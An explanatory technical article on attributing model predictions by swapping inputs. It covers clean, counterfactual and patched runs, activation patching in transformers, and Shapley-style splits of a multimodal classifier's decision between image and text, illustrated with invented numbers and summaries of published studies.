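# Causal tracing by swapping inputs: attributing a model's predictions by replacing one input at a time

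## How clean and counterfactual runs work

Causal tracing is a family of experiments for finding which parts of a neural network's input, and which parts of the network itself, cause a particular output. An experimenter runs the network once, changes one thing, runs it again and compares the results. Researchers developed these experiments mostly on language models, which read only text. The experiments extend easily to models with several kinds of input, or *modalities*, such as images, written questions, sound recordings and a robot's joint readings, because the experimenter can change one modality and keep the others fixed.

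A correct answer alone is weak evidence of what produced it. A vision-language model (one that takes an image and text and produces text) may answer "yellow" to a question about a banana because the banana in the picture is yellow, or because bananas in its training text usually were. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) distinguishes between these explanations by running models on a picture of a blue banana and on a picture of an ordinary yellow one.

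### Three runs

We can write a model's input as x = (image, text, state), where "state" means a robot's joint readings. A model without a body has no state entry. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses this notation for robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movement. The state entry is different from a network's *internal states*, or activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output.

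The *clean run* is a forward pass, one computation from input to output, on the original x. The *counterfactual run* is a forward pass on x′ = (image′, text, state), where image′ is another realistic image from a donor and the text and joint readings are unchanged. If the model generates its output with some randomness, both runs must use the same random numbers, as they do in the robot study, so that chance differences aren't mistaken for an effect of the image. In the *patched run*, the experimenter runs the model on one of the inputs, overwrites an internal state partway through with the value saved from the other run, and lets the model finish the computation.

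Comparing the clean run with the counterfactual run shows whether the image matters to the output, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Showing where in the model the image's information acts requires a patched run, which copies internal states from one run into another, a method called *activation patching*. The comparison alone can't show that the layer under study is involved, because a model can depend heavily on its image even if that layer plays no part.

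The label "clean" is arbitrary. If one run uses a photograph of a puppy and the other a photograph of a goat, the experimenter could swap the names of the runs without changing either image. But the model must work properly on both. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, keep only the image pairs for which the model answers correctly both times. The input that changes can also be the prompt, as in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), where the image stays fixed.

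An *input swap* replaces an input, or one attribute of it, with a donor's value. A *token exchange* replaces chosen words of the prompt with others of equal length, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call this symmetric token replacement. *Noise corruption* adds random numbers to the model's encoding of the input until the information is gone. A *corrupted run* is any run on an altered input. After a swap or an exchange, the new input normally has its own correct answer (Rome, for the Colosseum). Noise provides no alternative answer and may push the model off-distribution, into conditions unlike any it met in training. Noise corruption and token exchange can lead to different conclusions about which parts of the same model matter.

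### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*, which for text are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of *layers*, 48 of them in the language model GPT-2 XL. Inside a layer, *attention heads* move information from one token's position to another, and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each position by itself. Both add their results to a running total at that position, the *residual stream*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

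h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the residual stream at token i after layer l, a is what attention adds there and m is what the MLP adds. From the last position's final total the model computes a raw score, a *logit*, for every token that might come next.

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design of vision-language models. A vision encoder processes the image, and a bridge module connects the encoder to a large language model, which handles image tokens alongside text tokens. Robot policies often add an action expert, a module that produces the movements.

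In most language models, attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the image comes first and the question second, changing the question does not alter the internal states at the image tokens, so copying those states between runs has no effect. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) omits all positions before the first differing word for this reason. Of the three policies in the robot study, π0.5 is an exception because it lets image and instruction tokens exchange information both ways.

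### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, someone shows a model a picture of a puppy and asks "puppy or goat?". The *logit difference*, which is the logit for "puppy" minus the logit for "goat", is +4. With a goat picture and the same question, it is −3. The *total effect* of the swap is 4 − (−3) = 7, so the image matters.

To find out where, the experimenter runs the model on the goat picture again. At some middle layer, the states saved from the puppy run overwrite the states at the image tokens. The logit difference comes out at +0.5. The gain of 3.5 is the *indirect effect* of the swap through those states, the part of the image's influence that they can pass on by themselves. Dividing by the total effect gives the *recovery score*:

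(patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual) = (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it closed the whole gap. Experimenters usually repeat the patch at every layer and for several groups of tokens. Some of the results are true by construction. Overwriting all the image tokens before the first layer recreates the clean run, so the score has to be 1, and Meng and colleagues note that restoring the last token's final state also fully recovers the original prediction. The layers in between are more informative. If the score for the image tokens drops at some depth while the score for the question's tokens rises, information about the animal has moved from the image tokens to the question's tokens.

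Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logits fit the way a transformer computes. Each component adds something to the residual stream, and so adds something to the logit difference. Probabilities depend exponentially on the logits, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In the puppy example, if "puppy" and "goat" were the only possible answers, the probability of "puppy" would be about 98% in the clean run, 5% in the counterfactual run and 62% in the patched run. Measured in probabilities, the same patch would score 0.62 instead of 0.5. Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a component that favours animal words in general.

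The logit difference has a weakness too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can make a patch look successful when the patch has simply broken the model. Suppose a patch damages the goat run so badly that the two answers get equal logits. The logit difference is then 0 and the recovery score is 3/7, or 0.43, even though the patch carried no information about puppies. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

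Published scores differ in their details. Salazar and colleagues use the probability of the counterfactual image's answer and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, because a tiny gap between the two runs can send the ratio anywhere. Clipping has a cost, though. Some attention heads consistently work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves those heads out can recover more than 100% of performance, which a clipped score would hide. For a robot there are no answer words to compare. The robot study measures how far a patch moves the arm's predicted path towards a reference path, as a fraction of the distance between the original and the reference:

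E = ⟨patched − original, reference − original⟩ / ‖reference − original‖²

The angle brackets are a dot product, so movement at right angles to the reference direction counts for nothing.

### Two directions of patching

The example copied a clean state into the counterfactual run. Copying the other way, from the goat run into the puppy run, is a different experiment and may give a different number. Say the reverse patch lowers the puppy run from +4 to +1 (also invented):

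| Image the model receives | Patched states from the puppy run | Patched states from the goat run |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy | +4 (clean run) | +1 |
| Goat | +0.5 | −3 (counterfactual run) |

Putting the clean states into the goat run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the clean answer. Taking them out of the puppy run tests whether they are *necessary* to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests "denoising" and "noising", which are unfortunate names because neither test needs random noise. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, also links the first test to sufficiency and the second to necessity.

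In the table, adding the puppy states raises the logit difference by 3.5, and removing them lowers it by 3. If the patched states' contribution simply added to the other contributions, the two figures would be equal. The difference of 0.5 is an *interaction*, an effect that comes from the combination and not from either part alone. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the general rule. The total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, where "direct" means changing the input while holding the intermediate state fixed. Here the reverse change, from puppy to goat with the puppy states held in place, takes the logit difference from +4 to +0.5. That is a direct effect of −3.5, so the total effect is 3.5 − (−3.5) = 7. Adding the direct and indirect effects of the same change gives 4 + 3.5 = 7.5, which is too high. That sum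 equals the total effect in linear systems, but neural networks are nonlinear.

Restoring a component in the corrupted run and spoiling it in the clean run can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B feeding a third, C. If C needs both, restoring A alone has no effect because B still carries the wrong value, but spoiling A alone breaks the answer. If C needs only one of them, restoring A works, but spoiling A has no effect because B still carries the right value. Real models contain cases of the second kind. Some attention heads become active mainly when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups replaced about 0.7 of the lost contribution. Spoiling the original head in the clean run would then show only about 0.3 of its real strength.

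Sufficiency is also a weaker finding than it seems, because a state late in the model already contains the results of every layer before it. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, an early attention head combines "Nobel" with "Peace" and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, even though the neuron normally depends on the head's output. *PatchLens* (2026) makes a suitably narrow claim, that a successful patch shows the activation was sufficient to produce the behaviour in the context of that particular target prompt.

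### Where the method and its names come from

In Pearl's example, a drug treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To isolate the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. This is rarely feasible with people, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

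In a neural network, it is easy to change one component while keeping the input fixed, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They did this with individual neurons and attention heads. After "The nurse said that", their language model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 31.5% and 2.4%, raising the ratio of "he" to "she" from about 0.14 to about 13. To measure a neuron's share of this change, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". They ran similar tests on attention heads, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them.

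Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, made the test stricter by predicting the exact output. For example, a network that adds three numbers might store the sum of the first two at some location. To test this hypothesis, we can run the network on (1, 2, 3) but overwrite that location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the answer should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and any other answer counts against it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call this operation an *interchange intervention*. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, later tried a version of this on a small GPT-2 trained to do such sums. The three numbers stayed separate up to layer 4 and the full sum was in place by layer 11, with no clean switch in between.

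The name "causal tracing" comes from Meng and colleagues. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, and restored one internal state at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

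Since then, researchers have used the name "causal tracing" more broadly. Lin and colleagues apply it to interventions on internal states in general, the subtitle of *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* uses it for patching between two realistic inputs without noise, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists activation patching, causal tracing and interchange interventions as synonyms. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend dropping the term to avoid confusion, but researchers still use it, so a reader who meets it has to check how the experimenters altered the input.

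### What a different donor changes

An input swap attributes the output to the *difference* between the clean value and the donor's value, so it cannot detect the effect of anything the two share. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation finds where the model keeps track of the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, but misses those that determine that the sentence is in English or that the answer should be a place, since both prompts share those properties. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task".

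So a low recovery score can mean either that the component plays no role or that it holds the same value in both runs. With a goat as the donor, any part of the model that detects an animal will seem to play no role in the puppy experiment. A parked car as the donor could reveal its role. A second photograph of a puppy would be a poor donor because the total effect would be close to zero, and calculating each recovery score involves dividing by it. Research groups that want to compare results therefore have to agree on donors as well as models. The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes in advance which counterfactual goes with each original input.

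Patching removes the original state, but it also adds content from the donor. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied a small language model, early in its training, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, but at that stage the model preferred John, with an average logit difference of −0.753. Replacing the internal states at the second "John" with states from a sentence that had a different name there raised the figure to +0.200. Using random vectors of matching size instead raised it to +0.167, so most of the improvement came from destroying the old state and hardly any from the donor's content. This kind of control takes little compute, and without it researchers can't tell the two effects apart.

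Even two ordinary inputs can produce an odd patched run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean state may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. Halfway through the patched run, the puppy-and-goat model has puppy states at its image tokens and goat-derived states everywhere else, a mixture that perhaps no real picture would create. The book recommends patching unrelated states as a control and checking that the effect holds on new examples.

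## Dividing a classifier's decision between image and text

Input swaps can show how much of a decision comes from each input without any patching. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and its written report. It predicts pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, although the report rules this out. The paper's method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), assigns 86.8% of the prediction to the image, 12% to the text and 1.2% to the interaction between them. The classifier was relying on a tube visible in the X-ray, and removing that part of the image changed the prediction to fluid around the lung. The tube is a *shortcut*, a cue that often accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't evidence for it.

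### Four runs and three terms

CMA generates a counterfactual image and a counterfactual text which together change the prediction. It then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and counterfactual inputs. In each run it records the log-odds of the class that the classifier originally predicted, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class. Here is a set of invented scores:

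| | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4 | 1 |
| Counterfactual image | −1 | −2 |

A score of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 98%, and −2 to about 12%. Let v(I, T) be the score with both inputs original, v(I) the score with only the image original, v(T) the score with only the text original, and v(∅) the score with neither. The three terms are

image = v(I) − v(∅) = 1 − (−2) = 3

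text = v(T) − v(∅) = −1 − (−2) = 1

interaction = v(I, T) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅) = 4 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 2

The image and text terms are called *main effects*. Starting from the fully counterfactual input, restoring the image alone adds 3 to the score, and restoring the text alone adds 1. If the two effects were additive, restoring both would bring the score to 2. The score is 4, and the extra 2 is the interaction. The three terms always sum to the difference in score between the clean run and the fully counterfactual run, which is 6 here.

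The experimenter can instead start from the clean run and swap one input at a time. Swapping the image lowers the score from 4 to −1, an effect of 5, and swapping the text lowers it from 4 to 1, an effect of 3. These effects add up to 8, 2 more than the total effect of 6. The excess is the interaction, which is included in both effects because either swap alone removes it.

### When single swaps mislead

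The mismatch is larger in two extreme cases. In one, either input alone is enough for the prediction, as when an X-ray and a report both clearly show the same fracture. In the other, the classifier needs both, as when the text asks about an object that only the picture shows.

| Case | Four scores: both original, image only, text only, neither | Effect of swapping the image alone | Effect of swapping the text alone | Image, text and interaction terms |
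|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4, 1, −1, −2 | 5 | 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Either input suffices | 4, 4, 4, −2 | 0 | 0 | 6, 6, −6 |
| Both inputs needed | 4, −2, −2, −2 | 6 | 6 | 0, 0, 6 |

If either input suffices, each single swap has no effect, and an experimenter who made only those swaps would conclude that neither input matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Without Suzy's rock the bottle would still have broken, and the same goes for Billy's, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause at all. Mueller's concern is with components inside a network, which are far too numerous for anyone to test every combination. A classifier with two inputs has only four combinations, so here the exhaustive test is cheap. (Backup routes inside a model create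 a similar problem for patching.)

If the classifier needs both inputs, swapping either one removes the whole effect, so the two effects add up to 12, twice the total.

The fourth run, with both inputs swapped, separates these cases from others with the same first three scores. Scores of 4, 4 and 4 also fit a classifier that ignores both inputs, but then the fourth score would be 4 instead of −2. Scores of 4, −2 and −2 also fit a classifier that adds two separate contributions of 6, but then the fourth score would be −8. A large effect from a single swap shows that the input matters in that context, but a zero effect doesn't show that the input is irrelevant. The single effects are shares of the total only if the interaction is zero, and checking that requires the fourth run.

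### Who gets the interaction

A common way to divide the total between two inputs is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. In the worked example, the image adds 3 if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so its share is 4. The text adds 1 if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so its share is 2. Each share equals the input's main effect plus half of the interaction, and the shares add up to 6.

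The Shapley values are 3 and 3 both when either input alone suffices and when both are necessary, so they can't distinguish these two extreme cases. CMA therefore reports the interaction separately, using the Shapley-Taylor index that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) introduced in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*.

The Shapley-Taylor index matches the older Shapley interaction index when there are two inputs, but the two can differ when there are three. For example, suppose a model's score rises by 1 for each of three inputs present and by a further c if all three are present. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs c/3, for a total of c. The older index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c, which is more than the c that the interaction adds to the score.

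*MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the same four-score difference to one image patch and one word at a time, and interprets a positive result as synergy and a negative one as conflict or redundancy. This interpretation assumes that the main effects are positive. In a model of house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found many pairs of features that each lowered the predicted price on their own but had a positive interaction. The features in these pairs were substitutes, probably because they were correlated, and the positive interaction corrected for counting the same reason for a lower price twice.

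### InterSHAP, EMAP and MM-SHAP

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced InterSHAP, a measure built from the same four runs. InterSHAP takes its replacements from randomly chosen training examples, averages over several of them, and reports the interaction as a percentage of the summed sizes of all the terms. For two inputs its algebra is identical to CMA's, so the two measures differ mainly in where the replacements come from.

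One test of InterSHAP used artificial data in which each modality was a list of about 100 numbers. In one dataset, each modality contained a hidden bit and the label depended on whether the two bits differed, so neither modality was informative alone. InterSHAP attributed 98.0% of a trained network's behaviour to interaction between the modalities. The figure was 0.2% when one modality contained all the information. It was 38.6% when both contained the same information, so redundant data do not guarantee a low score.

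A percentage of this kind discards the signs of the terms. The worked example has terms of 3, 1 and 2, so its interaction share is 2/6, or 33%. When either input suffices, the terms are 6, 6 and −6, and the interaction share is also 33%, even though the inputs duplicate each other in this case and reinforce each other in the worked example.

The measured interaction also depends on the output scale. InterSHAP was designed around class probabilities, while CMA uses log-odds. Converting the worked example to probabilities gives 0.98, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, and the interaction share falls from 33% to about 12% with no change to the classifier. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) adapts InterSHAP to brain tumour patients and uses the logarithm of the predicted risk, because taking the exponential would create interactions that the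 network had not learned.

Averages over a dataset can also hide interactions. Wenderoth and colleagues applied InterSHAP to a network that classifies blood-forming cells from RNA and protein measurements, and the overall interaction between the two was 1.9%. For B-cell progenitors, which made up 1.4% of the cells, the interaction accounted for about 0.45 of a 0.52 rise in the predicted probability.

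Before InterSHAP, Hessel and Lee (2020) asked in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* whether interactions make a classifier more accurate. Their method, EMAP, runs the classifier on every pairing of the images and texts in a dataset. It then replaces each score with the average for that text plus the average for that image, minus the overall average. This is the closest approximation that contains no interaction. If the dataset has only two image-text pairs, the pairings are the four runs above. The scores average 1.5 for the original text, 2.5 for the original image and 0.5 overall, so EMAP replaces the clean score of 4 with 1.5 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 3.5.

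If accuracy drops after this replacement, the interactions were useful. For LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on a dataset designed to require both inputs. On seven tasks built from social media posts, however, removing the interactions often reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all, even where a model capable of learning them had outperformed a simpler one. EMAP can't detect interactions that don't affect accuracy. When Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network on random labels, where no method could beat chance, EMAP showed almost no effect, while InterSHAP attributed 57.8% of the network's behaviour to interaction.

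*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives another reason not to base the score on accuracy. Suppose a model correctly judges that a picture of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat. If the picture is replaced with another unrelated one, the model will still correctly report a mismatch. Accuracy hasn't changed, so an accuracy-based score would give the picture no importance, even though the model may have compared it with the caption.

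MM-SHAP estimates a Shapley value for each word and image patch by masking random subsets of them, then adds up the absolute values within each modality. This gives a split between text and image with no interaction term. Because the values are absolute, opposite effects don't cancel, so two patches with effects of +1 and −1 add 2 to the image's total even though their combined effect is zero. A modality that hardly affects the prediction can therefore receive a large share.

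### Generating the counterfactuals

CMA produces its replacement inputs with *diffusion models*, networks trained to reconstruct data from a corrupted version. For images, it adds noise to the original and uses a diffusion model to remove it, which produces a realistic variant of the original. It can also restrict the edit to the pixels in a small window. For text, a second diffusion model masks lines or sentences and fills the gaps with others from its training material. CMA considers only replacements to which this model assigns a reasonably high probability, and favours those that make the classifier less confident in its original prediction.

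The search develops many candidates at once. It first chooses the text by testing it alongside the original image, then keeps that text fixed while it develops the image. At intervals it weights each candidate by (1 − p)^λ, where p is again the probability of the original class and λ sets how strongly the search favours candidates that flip the prediction. It copies the promising candidates and drops the others. The search needs the classifier's scores but not its internal states or gradients (the derivatives used in training), so CMA can work through a commercial interface that returns answer probabilities.

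A candidate is accepted only if it changes the predicted class and keeps the new class when the diffusion model adds and removes noise several times. This check screens out flips caused by fragile pixel patterns, but it doesn't test whether the edit makes medical sense. CMA keeps a small number of accepted candidates, preferring those close to the original, and averages the four scores over them. It runs the mixed pairs as they are, even if the image and text don't fit together. If no candidate passes, CMA uses the one with the lowest score and flags the search as unsuccessful.

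### Classifiers with a known answer

To test the attributions, Hasić and colleagues built classifiers whose dependence on image and text they could control. Each example paired a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing an independently chosen number. They trained one classifier to report the digit, which requires only the image, and another to report the number, which requires only the text. They explained 100 predictions from each classifier and repeated the process with three random seeds.

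| Method | Image-biased classifier: image, text, interaction | Text-biased classifier: image, text, interaction | Right modality ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 87.7%, 4.9%, 7.3% | 4.8%, 88.5%, 6.7% | 100% and 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2%, 1.8%, 7.0% | 2.0%, 91.9%, 6.1% | 100% and 100% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0%, 55.0%, none | 35.4%, 64.6%, none | 28% and 97% |

CMA and InterSHAP both identified the correct modality every time, and InterSHAP assigned slightly more of the attribution to it. Generated counterfactuals were therefore no better than random donors at this task. MM-SHAP attributed both classifiers' decisions mostly to text, so its 97% on the text-biased classifier is weak evidence that it was tracking the classifier's behaviour.

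These were easy cases, since each classifier needed only one of its two inputs. They confirm that the method doesn't always favour the same modality, but don't test whether it divides credit correctly when both inputs matter.

### Finding planted shortcuts

CMA looks for predictions whose attributions are unusual for that classifier. It doesn't treat a high share for one modality as a fault in itself, because the image may well contain the best evidence. It measures the distance from a prediction's three signed terms to their 25th nearest neighbour among those of a reference set of inputs, then ranks that distance against the same measurement for the reference inputs.

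Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data to test whether this would work. In a digit task, a small marker in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line of text beginning "Site:" revealed the label in another 2%. In a collection of 2,182 chest X-ray studies, a hospital marker printed on the image indicated an abnormal result in 6% of them. They evaluated only the cases where the classifier followed the shortcut even though the other evidence contradicted it.

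CMA's ranking separated the shortcut cases from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut case ranks as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays. InterSHAP scored 0.985 and 1.000.

Flagging individual cases was harder when the shortcut was in the text. At a threshold of 0.10, CMA flagged every image shortcut and raised no false alarms, but it caught only 73.8% of the text shortcuts. Loosening the threshold to 0.20 raised that to 81.0%, but CMA then falsely flagged 4.4% of the ordinary digit inputs and 6.7% of the ordinary X-rays. Each group had at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray studies. The 73.8% is consistent with 31 detections in 42 runs (14 inputs with three seeds each), so a couple of different inputs could have changed it noticeably.

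The design of the X-ray test also made the shortcut easier to detect. Ordinary predictions drew 71.7% of their attribution from the text, and the planted image shortcut raised the image's share from 18.8% to 77.7%. The test included no shortcut in the report, which would have had much less room to make the profile look unusual because the text's share was already high. The method could also miss a common shortcut. If more than 25 of the reference inputs relied on the same shortcut, a new case's nearest neighbours could all be among them, making the case look normal.

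CMA was clearly better at locating the shortcut. The score is the area shared by the edited region and the planted marker, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. CMA scored 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, while the best competing methods scored 0.56 and 0.15. CMA scored 1.00 on the "Site:" line. InterSHAP gives no location because it swaps whole inputs. In one example, the classifier read a 7 as a 0 because of the corner marker. Removing the marker restored the answer to 7, while editing only the text left it at 0.

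### Forty-seven dermatology cases

Hasić and colleagues also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph, a written description and five possible answers. Among the 16 cases with the shortest descriptions, the average attribution was 41.8% to the image, 29.8% to the text and 28.4% to the interaction. Among the 15 with the longest, it was 16.1% to the image, 52.7% to the text and 31.2% to the interaction.

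This fits what Buckley and colleagues (2023) reported in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*. Across 1,014 medical cases, models became more accurate as the text became more informative, and even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis made them misread images they could otherwise interpret correctly.

The dermatology result is weaker evidence that CMA's percentages are right. The short and long descriptions belonged to different patients, so the cases may have differed in other ways, and the rank correlation between length and text attribution was a modest 0.36. A longer description also gives the search more sentences to edit, which could by itself raise the text's share. Nobody knows the true division for these cases. The large interactions suggest that a two-way split like MM-SHAP's would have left out a substantial part of the model's behaviour.

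### How the choice of counterfactual affects the result

CMA selects its counterfactuals because they change the prediction, so it would be circular to treat a large total difference between the clean run and the fully counterfactual run as a finding. The division of that total between image and text is more informative, but it shows only which input accounts for the difference between this case and a nearby case with another outcome.

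*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) defends that choice for loan applications. An applicant who has been refused usually wants to know how they differ from similar applicants who were accepted. Comparing them with the average customer, who may own a home and have a much older account, answers a different question. In one of the paper's examples, the same feature of the same applicant, under the same model, seemed to protect against refusal when the comparison group was the whole training set, but counted towards it when the group was similar, accepted applicants.

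A more serious problem arises when the search leaves one input unchanged, which the rules allow. If the counterfactual image is identical to the original, then v(I) equals v(∅) and v(I, T) equals v(T), so the image term and the interaction are both zero by construction and the text receives 100%. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge this in a test where they gradually erased one input. Once that input was completely blank, it was the same in all four runs, so the other input had to receive 100%.

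This matters most when the classifier needs both inputs. Changing either one is then enough to flip the prediction, so a search that prefers small edits may change only the text. If it does, the score would be 4 with both original inputs, −2 with only the original image, 4 with only the original text and −2 with neither. These scores give terms of 0 for the image, 6 for the text and 0 for the interaction, even though the true effect is entirely interaction. This is less of a problem when either input suffices, because the search has to change both to flip the prediction. Averaging several counterfactuals helps only if they don't all leave the same input unchanged. The search also treats the two modalities unequally, because it uses the classifier's scores to propose and select text edits but only to select image edits.

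The close agreement with InterSHAP on the biased classifiers suggests that selecting for flips did little harm there. Random donors would be a useful check elsewhere too, especially when CMA gives a share close to zero. They also take much less compute. Each random donor requires only three runs beyond the clean one, whereas generating counterfactuals takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, or roughly 12 to 20 hours for a thousand inputs. An auditor could screen a large collection with random swaps and use the diffusion search only for suspicious cases, where it's worth knowing which part of the image or text changes the answer.

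## Blanking an input, shuffling it, or making it contradict the rest

CMA searches for a replacement that changes the prediction, but three simpler tests need no search. An experimenter can blank out an input, swap it for one from another random example, or replace it with one that contradicts the model's other information. Suppose someone asks a model how many legs the horse in a photograph has. A black image tests whether the model can answer without a picture. A random picture from the dataset, perhaps of a kitchen, tests how it responds to an irrelevant one. A picture of a five-legged horse tests whether the model relies on the picture or on general knowledge. A model that answers "four" for the black image and the kitchen may still read pictures well, because four is a sensible guess. But if it answers "four" for the five-legged horse, it isn't following the picture.

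### Blank replacements

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, used blanks to find which parts of a video, recording or document a model relies on when it answers a question. They divided each input into units, such as one second of sound or one passage of text, and hid a unit by replacing it with black frames, silence, a black image or blank tokens of the same length. Cutting out a second of sound instead would shift everything after it, and that shift alone could change the output.

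The model doesn't write a new answer to the altered input. Yan and colleagues keep its original answer y, which has T tokens, and measure how much less probable that answer becomes:

ℓ(y | x) = (1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

drop(H) = ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x with H hidden)

Here H is the set of hidden units. The logarithms are natural, so a drop of 0.42 means that each token's probability falls to about 66% of its original value, on (geometric) average. Hiding almost anything lowers the probabilities somewhat, so Yan and colleagues subtract the average drop from hiding the same number of randomly chosen units and call the difference the *lift*.

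The obvious way to rank the units is to hide each one in turn, which took 16 to 41 extra runs per question on average. OmniTrace avoids these runs by adding up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to each unit in the last third of the layers. This requires access to the model's internals, but the blanking test that checks the ranking needs only output probabilities. For the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the results were:

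| Input | Hidden part | Drop, highest-ranked units | Drop, random units | Lift as a share of the one-by-one method's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 2 of 15 passages and images | 0.423 | 0.076 | 95% |
| Audio | 20% of the recording | 0.144 | 0.075 | 77% |
| Video | 20% of the clip | 0.020 | 0.004 | 96% |

The drops for video are small because neighbouring seconds show much the same thing, so the model can still get the information from the remaining frames. Redundant inputs caused the same problem for single swaps in the classifier. The attention ranking also worked less well on another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, where its lift on documents was only 23% of the one-by-one method's. Yan and colleagues raised this to 96% by fitting a weight for each attention head to the results of blanking experiments. Attention can therefore save runs, but it needs to be checked by intervention on each new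 model.

The choice of replacement also matters. When Yan and colleagues replaced every token of a random passage with the same average embedding, the answer's log-probability fell by 1.70 per token, whichever passage they hid. When they used blank tokens instead, it fell by 0.03. Most of the larger drop therefore came from the strange replacement rather than the loss of the passage. For audio and video, the two kinds of replacement gave similar lifts.

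Even a blank input that causes no other problems can act as evidence. If the question is whether a video takes place at night, black frames suggest that it does. The noise images that some researchers use with patching and the constant sensor readings used with robots carry similar risks.

### Shuffling one modality across a dataset

A random donor avoids strange blanks, because every replacement is a real input. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, shuffled one modality across a test set and measured the loss of accuracy:

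P(image) = accuracy with the original images − accuracy with images from random examples

To compare tasks, they divided this drop in accuracy by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. To compare models on one task, they divided it by the model's own accuracy. For example, LXMERT answered 69.0% of the questions in a large photograph dataset correctly, and 36.5% after they shuffled the images, so its raw score is 32.5 percentage points. Always guessing the most common answer gets 31.4% right, so the score for comparing tasks is 32.5 / 68.6, or 47%.

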